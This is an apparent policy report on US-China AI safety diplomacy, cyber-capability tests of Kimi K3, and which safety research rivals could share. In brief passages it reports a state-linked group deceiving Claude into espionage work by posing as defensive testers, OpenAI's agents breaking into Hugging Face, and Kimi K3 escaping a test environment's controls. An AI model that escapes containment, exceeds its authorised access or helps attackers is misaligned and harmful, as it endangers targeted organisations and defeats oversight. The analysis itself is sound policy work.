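CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published the latest assessment, of Kimi K3, on 23 July. They used ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the method). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The model also completed the 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, fewer than Mythos Preview did in April.

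CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry and restricts exports to China, so Chinese readers have some reason to distrust its comparisons. The British institute's involvement makes this comparison more credible, although the two institutes did not name the American models.

The same tests also gave Washington a reason to worry, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not block work on exploits or offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An attacker might therefore prefer it to a stronger American model, which is the "safety arbitrage" that Kyle Chan warned about.

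### Whose models attackers use

On 20 November, Bessent made a much stronger claim than the tests support, and the public record contradicts it. He told the television channel CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, according to the Portuguese-language report *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* in Folha de Pernambuco.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The group attacked about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. It split the work into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude the work was defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published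 too little technical detail for others to check its account. Beijing routinely denies carrying out such operations.

In September 2026 Anthropic described another case, in which a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search for software flaws. The group, whose operators included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic also reported misuse by Russia-linked actors. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

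A weaker version of Bessent's claim could still be true. American companies can monitor use of the models they host, and they sometimes publish what they find, but nobody else can see the prompts when an attacker runs a downloaded Chinese model on his own machine. Known cases therefore probably overstate the share of attacks that use American models. Nobody knows by how much, and Bessent gave no evidence in his reported remarks.

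The espionage campaign also complicates the fear of foreign models. If Anthropic identified the attackers correctly, the Chinese state used an American model, and Washington could have reduced that danger by regulating an American company. Chen was warning about a family of models that hackers working for his own government had apparently used.

### Fears in common and fears in conflict

The two governments' fears are most alike on runaway agents. There is a Chinese example as well as the American ones. Reuters reported that in August Kimi K3 got past the controls of a British test environment. Both countries could be harmed by the other's agents, though Beijing probably has more to fear because American models are more capable. Both governments also fear misunderstanding an accident. Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, called in September for caution with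 military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation, and Bessent gave a similar reason for the dialogue with Beijing in November.

Both governments also fear criminals and other non-state attackers, though they disagree about who supplies them. Bessent blames the spread of Chinese models. Chen wrote that "some countries and organisations" can already find large numbers of flaws, and that AI makes attacks cheaper and easier. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials have talked to Alibaba and other developers about the risks of the companies' own models. In August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed that the more dangerous a model is, the fewer people should have access to it.

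A rule of that kind would suit Washington, and China might adopt it for its own protection. In a fictional ChinaTalk scenario, a Chinese company publishes a model as good at hacking as Mythos, and criminals use it against Chinese companies. These companies are more exposed than American ones because they had never been able to use Mythos to repair their software. That risk would give Beijing a reason to limit open releases even if it cared nothing about American victims.

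Other fears are harder to settle, because one side is afraid of something the other side wants:

| Who is afraid | What it fears | Why the other side wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | American models that are good at hacking | They help Americans find and fix their own software flaws |
| Beijing | Chip controls and closed models | They help the United States keep its lead |
| Washington | Chinese open-weight models spreading around the world | They give China customers and influence over technical standards |
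| Washington | Distillation | It makes new Chinese models faster and cheaper to build |
| Washington | Censorship in Chinese models | It protects what Beijing calls political security |

In each of these cases, one government could feel safer only if the other gave something up. Making AI systems less prone to accidents would not help, and if anything, a more reliable American hacking model would worry Chen more.

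Washington and Beijing object to some of the same behaviour for opposite reasons. When people in China send prompts to American models, US agencies worry that the answers transfer American abilities to China, while Chen worries that the prompts reveal Chinese secrets to the United States. The agencies have advised American companies to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers, which gives Chinese users another reason to distrust the answers. Both governments might want less of this traffic, so each could reduce it without an agreement.

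Censorship is a harder problem. Kratsios complained that distillers could undo the mechanisms that keep American models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", while Chen wants to protect the party's ideology from content that foreigners generate. A joint safety test would have to leave out politics, or one government would pass a model that the other failed.

### What each government puts first

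Chen began with political security, which Bloomberg interprets as Beijing's greatest concern. That is probably right, but there are two reasons for caution. In Chinese doctrine, political security is the foundation of national security, so an official list of threats would usually start there whatever its subject. Chen is also an intelligence minister, and the internet regulator gives more attention to loss of control. But he was writing in an official Chinese magazine, mainly for Chinese readers, so the article is better evidence of Beijing's priorities than a speech to foreigners would be.

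Washington's first fear is that China will take the lead. Seth reported that Bessent called this America's "biggest risk" on AI in June, and in September Bessent said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter". He had a domestic reason to put it so strongly, as the Straits Times notes that he seemed to be addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. But it was more than a talking point, since the memo on distillation and the November chip rules fit what he said.

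Beijing's fear of foreign propaganda and Washington's fear of losing its lead in AI give them little reason to reach an agreement on AI safety. A channel for warning each other about AI accidents would not stop foreign propaganda in China or keep American models ahead. Both governments can still want the channel, since accidents also worry them, though less. But either might give it up if it seemed to interfere with its main concern.

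A larger American lead might in theory make Washington more willing to cooperate. In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called that lead "narrow and fragile" in the Korea Times article *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Later in the year, Tom's Hardware reported that the lead might have grown to nine months, as Chinese developers struggled to rent advanced chips and American companies made distillation harder. On one widely used index, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one scored 47.

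But measuring how good Chinese models are may not resolve American anxiety about them. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this anxiety depends more on how threatening China seems. For a year, tests had shown Chinese models behind, yet people kept describing China as about to catch up. When Qian visited Washington and asked several people who wanted a bigger lead how far ahead would be enough, none had a clear answer.

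## Whether fear has brought the United States and China to the table

The record from November 2023 to November 2026 only partly supports the idea that the United States and China talk about AI most seriously when both are alarmed by it. Officials began exploring talks again within weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, which worried both governments. But the two countries had already reached one agreement in 2024 without any such scare, and in 2026 they discussed AI within their trade negotiations, at a time when both presidents wanted their summits to go well.

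### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023, when Xi met President Biden in Woodside, California. Although Washington had tightened its controls on chip exports a month earlier, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. The meeting led only to permission for officials to start formal talks the following year. The idea of a "red phone" for AI is therefore older than Mythos, the Hugging Face break-in and the Trump administration's interest in the subject.

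Those officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent a large delegation with high hopes. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. The newspaper does not name the four or mention any agreement from the meeting. The one participant it names, Daniel Remler, led AI policy at the US State Department, so this is probably an American account of what the Chinese side did.

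Americans disagree about why the talks went badly. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, says that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thinks they found warnings about losing control of AI remote from their own plans. Chinese companies were mostly applying AI in particular industries, while American companies were trying to build AGI, which those warnings were mainly about.

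Remler doubts that China was so uninterested. He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that China fell behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen a different goal. He thinks the delegation in Geneva may have understood the danger and played it down. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind the United States, as some in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

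Chinese regulators published their first AI governance framework in September 2024, four months after Geneva, and it gives Remler some support. They wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that competed with humans for control, so some officials in Beijing were taking the possibility seriously that year, whatever the diplomats said. Either way, American concern was not enough to get an agreement from a government more worried about chips.

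Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Biden had about two months left in office, and Trump had just been elected to succeed him. The Los Angeles Times describes a broader agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the narrower version, an AI system could still sort the warnings on which a human based the final decision to launch.

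Sullivan called the Lima agreement "a breaking of the seal". No accident or frightening new model had come just before it, and it did not require either country to give up a model, a chip or any research. The two leaders already had long-standing reasons to fear nuclear war, but Lima shows that a modest agreement on AI is possible without a new scare.

### The lull of 2025

During the transition, Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. He says they took a more hands-off view of AI and "didn't seem particularly interested".

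In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which surprised Americans who had thought Chinese developers were much further behind. In November Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for spying. Neither event revived talks between the two governments. American officials saw R1 mainly as a sign that a competitor was catching up, and the espionage campaign as an attack. Both worries gave them more reason to pursue export controls and better defences than to talk to Beijing.

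Beijing seems to have been the more willing side by then. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, more than five months before Mythos. At the meeting, Xi named AI as one area where the countries could work together, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

The meeting produced a trade truce. The American list of its terms, reported in Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*, covers tariffs, soybeans, rare earths, the chemicals used to make fentanyl and Chinese investigations of American chip companies, but does not mention AI. Better relations and a Chinese offer were therefore not enough to put AI on the list while Washington was uninterested.

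### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. By the second week of May, officials had quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel, and they told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over the model in both capitals had prompted those discussions. A senior administration official said the White House wanted to use Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing "to open up a conversation" about a channel, though nobody had decided how formal it should be.

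Even so, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that week that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said most of them still saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

The two governments had many other quarrels. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese oil refineries and on three satellite companies whose images had helped Iran strike US forces. It also lists the White House memo on distillation and charges against a Californian mayor for acting as a Chinese agent, which prosecutors made public 48 hours before Trump landed. Both presidents still wanted a friendly meeting. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Trump hoped to open the Chinese market to American business, and Xi wanted a predictable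 relationship in which Washington did not obstruct China's rise.

The White House published the summit's results in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which does not mention AI. Under the deals it describes, China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm products a year. The two countries would set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Chinese officials have used often since.

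The fact sheet may leave out some of what was discussed, and Bessent said in May that the two countries could discuss AI. But the White House had good reason to announce an agreement if it had one. The summit probably opened a conversation, as the official had hoped, and went no further. This is some evidence against the view that fear alone produces agreements, because the alarm over Mythos was about a month old, the presidents were meeting in person, and the idea of a channel had been around since Woodside.

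Both governments had more to worry about over the summer, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. There is little public record of what American and Chinese officials said to each other during that time. China's commerce ministry later called a September meeting the "first dialogue" on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, so any summer talks were probably informal or took place outside those consultations.

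### The September agreement

That meeting took place in New York in the third week of September. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the two delegations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Bessent concentrated on creating the channel, Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

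The AI discussion was part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the round also covered tariff cuts, the new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement. The ministry called the AI dialogue the "first", which is accurate only within this trade forum, since the two governments had already met in Geneva to discuss AI. According to UDN, the negotiators agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year. If so, the trade negotiators had largely settled what the presidents announced.

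Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own list of results, within hours of the other. The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its sentences on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list in English. AI is the seventh of its eight points.

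| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
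| Channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Agreement to use "super intelligence" | No mention of any agreement |

The texts agree on nearly every point of substance, partly because they contain so few. Neither specifies what counts as an incident, who will answer a message or how soon one government must warn the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an incident would include a stolen model or a market crash. Neither text calls the channel a hotline or requires anything more than email. The Chinese original, which Yicai's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) reproduces, uses an ordinary phrase for a channel of communication.

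The small difference over dates left room for confusion. The Korea Times said "by November" probably referred to the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen. The Chinese text promises a dialogue during November, and UDN treats it as a separate meeting of officials. Both governments called it the "next" exchange, so they were counting September's talks as the first. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the US administration, says the inaugural talks were still to come.

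The only real conflict between the texts is over the name. The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) reports the White House's statement that the two countries had agreed to use "super intelligence" for "applicable technologies". China's foreign ministry politely avoided agreeing, saying only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name hardly matters, but the disagreement shows that the Trump administration can announce a shared understanding that Beijing has not confirmed.

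After its eight points, the Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but it does not connect the memorandum with AI. For now, the promised AI and military channels are separate projects, although an AI accident that affected weapons would concern both.

### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug but says big disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

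In public, Xi asked for more coordination against AI's risks. Trump told the regional summit that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Neither president announced that the channel was ready.

The day after the meeting, Bessent announced an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. If this counts as a result of the meeting, it is the most important one, but VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. According to Xinhua's account of the meeting, as relayed by Global Times, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, which could cover military AI but does not mention it.

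Bessent's words also leave the scope unclear. According to The Straits Times, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Lima was narrower than either because it concerned only nuclear weapons, but both governments treated it as an agreement. Given the dispute over "super intelligence", it is safer to regard the Shenzhen understanding as an American official's description of a conversation until Beijing confirms it.

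Officials had meanwhile been preparing the promised dialogue. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, again within the trade consultations, and had been discussing the agenda and attendees. It is unclear whether they met on that date.

The incident channel was not ready by the time of the Shenzhen meeting. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, published that day in the Brazilian magazine Veja, reported that the channel's details still had to be worked out in the coming days. Eight weeks after the presidents announced it, the two governments had agreed to build the channel but had no known way of using it. That is slow for a measure that both governments justified by how fast AI is developing, though not unusually slow for diplomacy.

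### How much of this was fear

American officials say that fear was a major reason the two countries began talking. They told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos prompted the discussions in May, and Sullivan, who has no reason to favor the Trump administration, agreed that its attitude had changed "in the past few weeks". In September, Bessent said that the dialogue might cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak. In his November speech, he said that the dialogue should protect both countries from risks and misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

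The timing supports the view that fear brought the two governments to the table. After Lima, they apparently did nothing together on AI for about 17 months. They began talking again roughly a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, and agreed on a channel about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. These events probably played some part.

But officials have reasons to present fear as their motive. Concern about a dangerous technology sounds more responsible than wanting an agreement to sign, and Bessent was speaking to an organisation that promotes good relations with China. The Chinese government has explained the dialogue differently. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and described it as part of building a constructive relationship with the United States. So most of the officials who say that fear led both governments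 to talk are American.

The channel is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Bessent was reviving an old proposal in September. The Chinese side had seemed keen on an alert system in 2023, before AI agents broke into other people's computers and gave frightened governments an obvious reason to want one.

The main rival explanation is that the two countries added AI to the agenda because relations were improving and they needed things to agree on. The AI talks took place within the trade negotiations, under the same officials. At the September summit the presidents also agreed to extend the truce by two months beyond 10 November, according to Mint. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, with a fourth meeting expected at the G20 in Miami in mid-December. Each summit goes better if the leaders have an agreement to announce, and a promise to set up a channel commits them to almost nothing.

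The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, one of the analysts who spoke to the Associated Press, thought the new working groups and crisis mechanisms were meant to make the improved relationship last longer. On his reading, the AI channel serves the same purpose as the Board of Trade and the military memorandum, and has little to do with any particular model's abilities.

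Comparing the meetings helps to test the two explanations:

| Meeting | Recent alarm about AI | Relations over trade and chips | Announced result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Mostly American | Chip controls in dispute | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | No particular event | Chip controls in dispute | Human control of nuclear weapons |
| Busan, October 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, nine months earlier | Truce agreed | None in the American list |
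| Beijing, May 2026 | Mythos, about a month earlier | Truce in force | None in the American list |
| Washington, September 2026 | Mythos, then the Hugging Face break-in | Truce extended | Dialogue and incident channel |

The truce cannot be the whole explanation, because it did not put AI on the American list of results in Busan or Beijing. The White House needed results from those summits too, and was content to announce agreements on soybeans and aircraft. AI became a more attractive subject between May and September, plausibly because AI agents broke into a company's network that summer. Officials may also have just needed those four months to agree on two sentences about AI after first discussing it.

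Fear cannot be the whole explanation either. The Geneva talks failed even though the Americans were worried, and the Beijing summit produced nothing in writing even though both sides were. Most likely, the alarm made Washington willing to discuss AI, and the truce and scheduled summits gave officials a venue and a deadline. With only one success after Mythos, nobody can tell whether the alarm or the diplomatic opening would have been enough alone.

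US export policy had also changed since the Geneva talks in 2024, when the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss export controls. By the autumn of 2026, Washington allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. This may have made it easier for Beijing to discuss safety without also discussing chips. There is no public evidence that anyone traded chip sales for safety talks.

American confidence may also have mattered. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's belief in an American lead gives the president "more leeway" to approve the discussions, according to The Straits Times. Bessent had said much the same in May. A president can feel comfortably ahead of China and still fear accidents with runaway agents. But if Chan and Bessent are right, fear of losing the race probably makes Washington less willing to talk.

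### Whose models caused the alarm

The alarm of 2026 began with Anthropic's Mythos, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so Washington was reacting largely to what American companies had built. When American officials worried about Chinese models, as they did over R1 and distillation, they responded with accusations, defensive measures and proposed sanctions. This record gives little reason to think that fear of foreign models brought the United States into talks with China.

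The two kinds of fear are hard to separate completely. An official who learned in April what Mythos could do might reasonably have wondered how long it would take a Chinese developer to build something similar and publish it. Bessent's concern about cyber weapons spreading to non-state actors could apply to Chinese open-weight models as well as American ones. But the American example had to come first, because until officials in Washington had seen such a model themselves, they had seen Chinese progress in AI as a reason to go faster.

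Beijing's fear of Mythos fits the question better, because for China it was a foreign model. Yet Beijing's willingness to talk does not seem to depend on that fear, since Xi had already shown interest in an emergency line in 2023 and offered to cooperate on AI in October 2025. Mythos may have made Chinese officials more eager to talk, or given them less reason to call the danger theoretical, as their delegation had in Geneva. Washington changed more clearly than Beijing between 2025 and 2026.

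Chinese leaders also had status as a motive, which has little to do with danger. In Busan, Xi said the two countries should show their responsibility as major powers, Fortune reports. Talks with Washington about such an important technology give China the standing of an equal, and a government that complains of American attempts to hold it back would want that whether or not it was afraid. In November, Bessent similarly said that the two nations should show how to combine competition with responsible leadership.

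If officials were afraid of each other's models, they acted on that fear more forcefully through export controls than through dialogue. The September agreement is not legally binding and sets no deadline for creating the channel, whereas the chip rules that the Commerce Department issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting are binding on companies.

The next few months should give better evidence, because the two-month extension of the truce runs out around 10 January 2027. If trade relations then get worse and officials still meet about AI, that will show they want the dialogue for its own sake. If the AI talks stop when the trade talks do, Wang's explanation will look stronger.

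## Whether rivals can share safety work without strengthening each other

AI research that makes a system safer often makes it more capable as well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, a developer trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but also better at its work. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a developer could also use RLHF to teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality.

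Governments that want their rivals' AI to be safer may strengthen those rivals by sharing safety work. The US government expects to exchange testing practices with China, and each side will have to decide what it can share without giving the other an advantage.

### Four risks and four areas of research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four ways in which joint work could backfire. It could advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities. It could help a rival catch up with the leader. It could reveal secrets about other technology. For example, to estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to a country's computer networks, researchers may need to know a lot about those networks. And it could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in)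 in software the two sides wrote together.

The paper rates four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
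| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the kind of safety work least likely to strengthen a rival when shared, because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how dangerous a model must be before its developer holds it back, without learning how each other's models work. The main danger is political, since states and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries.

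Rivals can cooperate on verification almost as safely, because they can limit each check to facts they have already agreed to disclose. A method for confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model does not improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare these limited checks to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

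Sharing safety work without strengthening a rival gets harder once inspectors enter a data centre, where they may learn about its hardware and security systems. A state that helps design the checks might build in a way to cheat them. The researchers suggest developing verification systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This is mildly encouraging for people who want limits on AI development, because those limits depend on verification, but the methods for checking AI hardware are still at an early stage.

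Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster for safety research, is useful for almost any AI work, so a partner could use it for harmful purposes. Sharing testing software is less risky. An international network of government safety institutes has already used British and Singaporean testing software in a joint trial, and Bucknall and colleagues think such tools probably reveal no national secrets.

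Sharing evaluations, or tests of a model's abilities and safety, can also strengthen a rival. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and the techniques they use can improve the model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid this problem by testing for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased content. But they would also lose most of the benefit, since biased answers do little harm across borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which brought together scientists from several countries, cites their paper in listing "risk evaluations" as an area where rivals could both gain. That is true of some evaluations, but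 the most useful ones are often the riskiest to share.

The ratings are informed opinions, and the paper does not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. None of its 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the paper probably reflects Western worries better than Chinese ones. Even so, no rating is higher than moderate, and the researchers say rivals should not rule out the harder areas.

### RAND's safer topics

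RAND was more cautious in January 2025. It suggested that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss how to manage risks.

One of its examples is interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside a model, mainly to check whether it is safe. In a few cases, discoveries in this field have inspired more efficient designs. These models are no safer, but they need less computing power, which would help a Chinese developer short of chips.

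RAND also worries about risk compensation. Just as seatbelts and brakes let drivers go faster, a slight gain in an AI system's reliability might lead China's armed forces to trust it with work it still could not do safely.

RAND partly accepts the argument that China's researchers are good enough to discover most of these methods themselves, but says that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

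RAND's preferred topics include:

- frameworks for managing risk
- "red lines", meaning levels of dangerous ability or behaviour that call for greater concern
- lessons from setting up and running a government safety institute
- incident reporting

If the two countries shared their work on incident reporting, the United States might learn more than it taught. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. American officials drafting a reporting requirement could usefully ask how the Chinese rules work in practice.

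RAND separates technical topics from non-technical ones, whereas Bucknall and colleagues ask what a particular project would reveal. Their approach works better for verification, which is highly technical but can reveal very little. RAND admits that its distinction does not remove the seatbelt problem, because a Chinese company with a good risk management system may feel safe releasing more powerful models.

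### Locks on nuclear warheads

Both works draw on a Cold War precedent. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code controlled by higher authorities, so a rogue officer or a thief cannot set it off. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union. It helped its main enemy keep control of weapons aimed at American cities because an unauthorised launch could have started a nuclear war.

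The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this decision and others in "Keep your enemies safer", a 2024 article in the European Journal of International Relations. He finds that sharing depends a lot on how complex the technology is. Early PALs were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their warheads. According to the summary of Ding's work in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), sharing more complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side may expose secrets in the process. For instance, an engineer helping to fit an elaborate lock deep inside a warhead would have to know a good deal about the warhead.

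The United States did not share permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with Pakistan, and its cooperation with China also had problems. RAND says that circumstances tended to favour sharing in both cases, but the countries' experts had not worked together enough beforehand. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness, which could increase the overall danger. Hostility alone cannot explain these decisions, since the Soviet Union was the most threatening of the three countries and got the most help.

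China and the United States had some contact on nuclear science, power and civil safety after the political opening of the early 1970s, which Hecker (2026) describes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. But engineers who discuss the safety of power stations don't necessarily trust each other enough to discuss warheads.

Such contacts can also lapse. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. Experts still met there unofficially in July 2026. This supports RAND's advice that American officials should get to know Chinese AI experts now, even if they have little to agree on yet.

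### A test for help with biological weapons

People in both the United States and China have proposed that the two countries share some AI safety methods, such as ways to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* suggests exchanging the best ways to red-team models for biological and chemical risks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would let each side share its tools for dealing with a short list of dangers, including biological weapons. In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University called for a mutual exchange of testing and red-teaming methods, according to *China-US Launch AI Dialogue*.

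The test should measure what *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) calls "harmful capability uplift", the help a determined person gets from a model beyond what search engines, public documents and ordinary software provide. A model that only repeats a textbook provides almost no uplift, even if its answers sound alarming.

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have access to the model with people who don't. For example, researchers could randomly divide 200 biology students into two groups of 100. One group can use only the internet, while the other can also use the model. Both groups attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that require some of the same skills as making a weapon. Graders who do not know which group each student was in then mark the results. If 20 students succeed without the model and 35 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage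 points.

"Evaluating Human-AI Safety" criticises evaluations by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, among others, for small samples, missing control groups and methods too inconsistent for meaningful comparison. The two countries could therefore benefit from a better common method even if they had no secrets from each other.

Washington could share most of the study's design, including how many students to recruit, how to divide them, how to choose a harmless substitute and how to keep the graders impartial. The two sides could also agree on how much uplift should stop a release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that evaluators distinguish a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For an open-weight model, the harmful abilities matter more, because users can remove the safeguards.

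Sharing this design would be much like explaining the principle of an early PAL. A Chinese developer could use the design to find out whether a model was dangerous but would learn almost nothing about how to build a better one.

Some parts of a safety test would have to stay secret. A detailed list of the steps that amateurs find hardest would help an amateur make a weapon, as would the answer key and the prompts that get the most dangerous help out of a model. Revealing the questions could also make the test less reliable, because if they get into a model's training data, the model may do well because it has seen them before.

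A sealed computing environment might solve part of this problem. One government would supply the questions and the other the model, and only a score would come out. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that testers can keep their data private this way. But the method works only for written questions, not for tests involving students in a laboratory, and both governments would have to trust the equipment. Even the score could be sensitive, since a hostile government could learn from a high score which model is worth stealing.

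The United States would benefit because Chinese companies publish more of their models, and a test before release might be the last chance to prevent harm. ChinaTalk's *US-China Biorisk Cooperation* adds that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, which make DNA to order. China would benefit if American developers used the same method, because an epidemic started with an American model could reach Shanghai. Most of the know-how would probably go to China, since RAND thought the United States clearly led in technical safety, but both countries would be safer.

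The *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026*, from NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, says that recent unofficial talks among experts showed significant agreement about the biological risks facing the two countries. It calls for more cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing biology, but does not commit either government to anything.

An American official might ask whether sharing a test of how much an AI model helps people develop weapons would aid a Chinese weapons programme, if there were one. A test of how much the model helps students would be of limited use to a state laboratory, which can hire experts, but a test of how much it helps experts would be more useful and more dangerous to share. The two governments could therefore start by sharing the student test and keep the expert test private.

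### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The American government controlled the warheads and could decide whether to share its locks, but private companies hold much of the important knowledge about AI. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes what a developer could tell outside testers. At a minimum, the developer might list the topics it excluded from its training data. A more open developer might estimate how much dangerous material got past its filters and explain how its safeguards determine what to block.

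All of this would help someone judge a model's biological risk, but some of it would also help an attacker. The same paper suggests using non-disclosure agreements for sensitive details, such as a company's policies on biological content. A government tester who had signed one probably could not share those details with the Chinese government.

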